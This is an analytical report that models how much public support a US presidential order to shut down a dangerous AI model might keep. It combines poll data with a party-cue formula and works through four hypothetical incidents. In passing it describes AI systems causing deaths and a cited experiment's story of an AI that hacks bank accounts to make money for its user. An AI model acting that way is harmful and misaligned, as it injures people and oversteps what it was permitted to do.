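Members of Congress voting on whether to extend a shutdown order would want to know what their voters thought of it. No poll has asked Americans about a shutdown ordered by a named president, so this report combines two kinds of poll answers to produce the illustrative estimates below. Readers who disagree with the assumptions can substitute their own.

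### A simple formula

Suppose people's opinion of an order is a mixture of what they think about switching off dangerous AI in general and what they think of the officials involved. For each party:

*support = (1 − λ) × abstract support + λ × named-actor support*

Here λ (lambda) is how far people follow party cues, on a scale from 0, where they judge only the policy, to 1, where they judge only the people involved.

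For abstract support, take the shares who wanted a guaranteed off switch in June: 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans. For named-actor support, take the shares who sided with Defense Secretary Hegseth against Anthropic in March: 4%, 17% and 62%. If a Republican administration ordered a shutdown and λ were 0.5, Democratic support would be half of 88% plus half of 4%, or 46%. Treating the three groups as equal in size gives these results:

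| λ | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 86% | 83% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 69% | 78% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 52% | 73% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 34% | 67% | 42% |

The order loses majority support when λ is a little above 0.6. Republicans account for only about an eighth of the decline, because most of them supported both the off switch and Hegseth.

The order could lose majority support without most people opposing it. Only 6% of voters disagreed with the off switch, and about 51% sided with Anthropic, averaged across the three groups. With those figures, the same formula gives 28% opposition when λ is 0.5. Opponents outnumber supporters only when λ is above about 0.78. A shutdown order mainly needs people to go along with it, so it could last for some time with less than half the public behind it.

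The biggest weakness is that siding with an official in a dispute differs from backing a shutdown. Many Democrats who rejected Hegseth's demands would probably welcome limits on a dangerous model, so 4% is likely too low. Some Republicans who sided with the military might dislike shutting down an American product, so 62% could be too high.

Other polls give a rough check. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 28% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 35% of all adults supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply. That implies about 23% of independents, if the three groups are the same size. With these figures, the majority lasts until λ reaches about 0.7. With approval of President Trump's AI policy instead (4% of Democrats, 15% of independents and 40% of Republicans), it lasts only until about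 0.54. Neither question was about a shutdown either, but the results are close enough that the choice of poll matters less than the value of λ.

The off-switch figures may also be too high, since the question mentioned no drawbacks. If true abstract support were 70% in every group, the majority would disappear at about 0.47. But an October AP-NORC poll provides some evidence that the sentiment is real, since about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

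### How far would people follow their party?

Ordinary news seems to change people's opinions less than many experiments suggest. *Real News, Weak Party Cues* summarizes a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte of how people respond to party positions in real news. Earlier experiments with artificial materials commonly found that people adopted their leaders' positions, but most people who read real stories barely changed their views. Real stories usually contain more detail about the policy. This suggests a low λ, as does Verasight's experiment, in which Bernie Sanders' name reduced Republican support for a proposal by only 11 points.

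Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) tested why party cues matter much more in some situations than in others. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people who received clear information about a policy relied less on party cues, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. A government that explains what a model did may therefore keep more support than one that asks citizens to put politics aside.

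People who intensely dislike the other party are harder to persuade. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment about the response to COVID-19 that used measures of partisan animosity from before the pandemic. People with high animosity didn't distinguish between the "United States" response and President Trump's. Leaving the president's name off a shutdown announcement probably wouldn't help persuade them.

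A different messenger might help with other people. *Endorsements vs. information*, a study conducted with health authorities, tested messages about vaccines and masks. Partisan endorsers often reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated, and an endorsement from Trump polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects and rarely polarized responses.

Together, these studies suggest that λ depends heavily on what people know. No study has measured it for an AI emergency, but a reasonable guess is 0.1 to 0.3 in the first week after an incident with clear facts, and 0.5 to 0.75 after months of argument over an unclear one.

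### What would people give up?

The formula also leaves out what people would lose. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February, 24% used them daily, and 38% of employed adults used them for work.

Most users don't seem to value generative AI tools very highly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 users in March whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen payment, one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated that half of users would accept about $11. In an earlier round of the research, which Collis presented, 44% were willing to give up the tools for $1.

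But the average value was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority depended heavily on the tools. About 12% of users refused even $500. If the same share of all chatbot users would refuse, that is roughly 6% of American adults. Frequent users and people who used AI at work also wanted more money than others. A small group with a lot to lose can organize against an order more easily than a large group with a mild complaint.

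These offers were hypothetical, and accepting one meant choosing to give up AI. A government order would offer neither money nor a choice, so people might resent it more than their answers suggest. The researchers also warn that respondents may not have considered AI built into other services, such as search engines and customer support. But the question covered every AI tool at once. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar valuations, which suggests that many would switch if they lost only one. The value people place on AI is also rising quickly, from a median of only about $3 in July 2025.

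The attempt to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, is the closest American example of a government trying to remove a popular service for security reasons. Support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. Net Influencer (2024) reports that support fell by 18 points among Republicans and 19 among Democrats, so loyalty to either party can't easily explain the decline. By early 2025 support was 34%, according to Pew Research Center.

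Support for a TikTok ban varied more with use of the app than with party. In the 2025 survey, 45% of nonusers and 12% of users supported a ban, compared with 39% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats, according to Net Influencer's *Support for TikTok Ban Down 16 Percent in Two Years*. Some of the gap between users and nonusers must come from people avoiding an app they already distrusted. The danger from TikTok was mostly theoretical, while a serious AI incident could have victims. Even so, support fell substantially while most users still had the app.

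### Four possible incidents

Forecasts are little help in predicting public reactions, because no forecasting site appears to have posted a question about how the public would respond to an AI disaster. The closest forecast is about policy. As of the summer, 820 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 21% chance that the United States would enact an AI safety law or executive order in 2026 (*Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*).

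The estimates in the next table therefore start from the formula. They assume that a Republican administration gives the order and keeps it in force for three months. Some are a few points lower than the formula's result, to account for doubts or losses that it leaves out. All are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Incident | λ in the first week | λ after three months | Points subtracted, first week / three months | Support in the first week | Support after three months |
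|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model clearly causes deaths | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 0 / 0 | 70–80% | 55–70% |
| An outage has an uncertain cause | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 10 / 10 | 45–60% | 30–45% |
| A foreign group misuses a model | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 5 / 5 | 65–75% | 50–65% |
| A model causes deaths, and the order cuts off services people rely on | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 5 / 15 | 65–75% | 40–55% |

The differences between the rows are more reliable than the individual numbers. A new development, such as a second attack or proof that officials lied, could push support well outside any of these ranges.

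If investigators in the hospital example quickly established that the model killed the patients, people would probably see switching it off as a fitting remedy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a small experiment in which 50 participants were given a story about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the harm. The story left out the developer, however, and after real deaths many people would also want to punish the company.

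After three months, Republican support would be about 15 to 25 points higher than Democratic support. But even at the top of the λ range, 46% of Democrats would still back the order. A president could probably keep a majority, especially if users had switched to another model.

**An outage of uncertain cause.** Suppose payment systems fail across several states, and officials suspect an AI agent but can't prove it. The estimate subtracts 10 points for people who don't believe the model was responsible. That deduction may be too small, although some doubters would accept a short shutdown as a precaution. λ is also higher, because people who can't judge the facts have more reason to rely on politicians they trust.

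The parties would probably split most in this case. After three months, support might be around 60% among Republicans and between 15% and 35% among Democrats. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also warns that people who have heard about one disputed incident may worry less about the next, because the story is familiar.

**Misuse by a foreign group.** If foreign hackers used an American model to attack hospitals, the president could expect a larger rise in public support than after an accident. Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. But voters might blame the hackers and ask why Americans should lose access to the model too. An order that cut off only foreign users would be easier to defend, if the company could identify them.

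In focus groups, Engagious found that conservatives were more worried than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting control of advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their support for a shutdown could fade if they thought it was helping China catch up.

Fear of a foreign rival also doesn't guarantee support for extreme measures. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which people read that China was about to hand control of its systems, including its military, to an advanced AI. In the scenario, their security advisers called this a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. Only 38% of participants authorized it. A strike could start a war, so the result is weak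 evidence of how many people would accept a shutdown. But it suggests that many people won't approve an extreme measure just because security officials recommend it.

**The loss of services people rely on.** In the last case, the hospital deaths are the same, but the government shuts down every model the company runs. Clinics lose their note-taking software, small firms lose their bookkeeping tools, and millions of people lose a chatbot they use every day. Most people would probably tolerate this in the first week. After three months, support for the shutdown might be about 15 points lower than if it had covered only the dangerous model.

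That figure is a guess based loosely on TikTok, where support fell by 18 points in about 16 months. The decline could be faster when people have lost a service, or slower if they remember the deaths. Much of the lost support would probably come from frequent users in both parties, so the order could fail without a wider partisan gap. A majority wants to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and a long shutdown of everyday services would feel much more like stopping it.

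### If a Democrat were president

Swapping the parties' named-actor figures gives a simple estimate for a Democratic administration. If 62% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans sided with the official, overall support at λ = 0.5 would still be 57%. But support would be 75% among Democrats and about 44% among Republicans, nearly the reverse of the result under a Republican administration.

The partisan gap in trust in the government's handling of AI has already reversed in this way. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. ABC News (2026) suggests that the change of president may be the reason. Overall distrust was 5 points lower under the Democratic president, so a Democratic administration might start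 with slightly more support, though many other things changed in those two years.

The effect would differ between the four cases:

- **Clear deaths:** Overall support might be a few points higher, because Democrats are keener on AI regulation and would no longer distrust the president giving the order. Republican support would fall, but visible victims would limit the damage.
- **Uncertain outage:** The partisan gap would reverse and might be just as wide. Overall support could be lower if Republican leaders called the incident a hoax, as President Trump did with AI risks in September.
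- **Foreign misuse:** Overall support would probably be higher. Many Republicans would see the order as a security measure, while Democrats would be more inclined to trust their own president.
- **Loss of services:** Little would change after three months, since users in both parties would miss the same services.

The TikTok case supports the prediction about foreign misuse. In April 2024, President Biden signed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a ban. Yet that summer, 42% of Republicans supported a ban, compared with 24% of Democrats. After Trump returned to office and delayed enforcement, the gap narrowed, with 39% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats in support. Party leaders may have had some influence, but Republicans seem to have cared more about China than about which president had signed the law.

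### Countries with less partisan hostility

An order might keep more support in a country where people dislike the other parties less. As an invented example, suppose 40% of opposition supporters, 45% of independents and 65% of government supporters sided with the official who gave the order. Combined with the American off-switch figures, these numbers would produce 68% support at λ = 0.5, 11 points more than in the United States. Support would not fall below half, however closely people followed their parties.

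*A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* found that Canadian politicians and the public largely agreed about COVID-19 across party lines in 2020. It argues that the public avoids polarization only when political leaders signal that they agree. Canadian leaders might not signal agreement over AI, but their recent cooperation on COVID-19 would make it easier.

The difference between countries may depend more on who gives an order than on what people think of AI. In a March paper on a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that, in European data, support for legal rules on AI depended largely on whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. A serious incident would give people an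 obvious reason to think it wasn't. But the same analysis found that people who saw AI as a risk had more ideological and emotional attitudes, so a frightening incident could also make the subject more political.

Less hostility between the main parties doesn't guarantee agreement. In Germany, the far-right AfD campaigned against pandemic restrictions that most other parties supported, and a similar party could attack an AI shutdown order while the rest of parliament defended it. The government would then face opposition from a determined minority instead of half the country, which is easier to manage.

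Most of these countries would also be acting against an American company. Few voters would feel loyal to it, and some might enjoy seeing their government stand up to it. But, as the British government argued in September, blocking a model at home would do little if it stayed available elsewhere.
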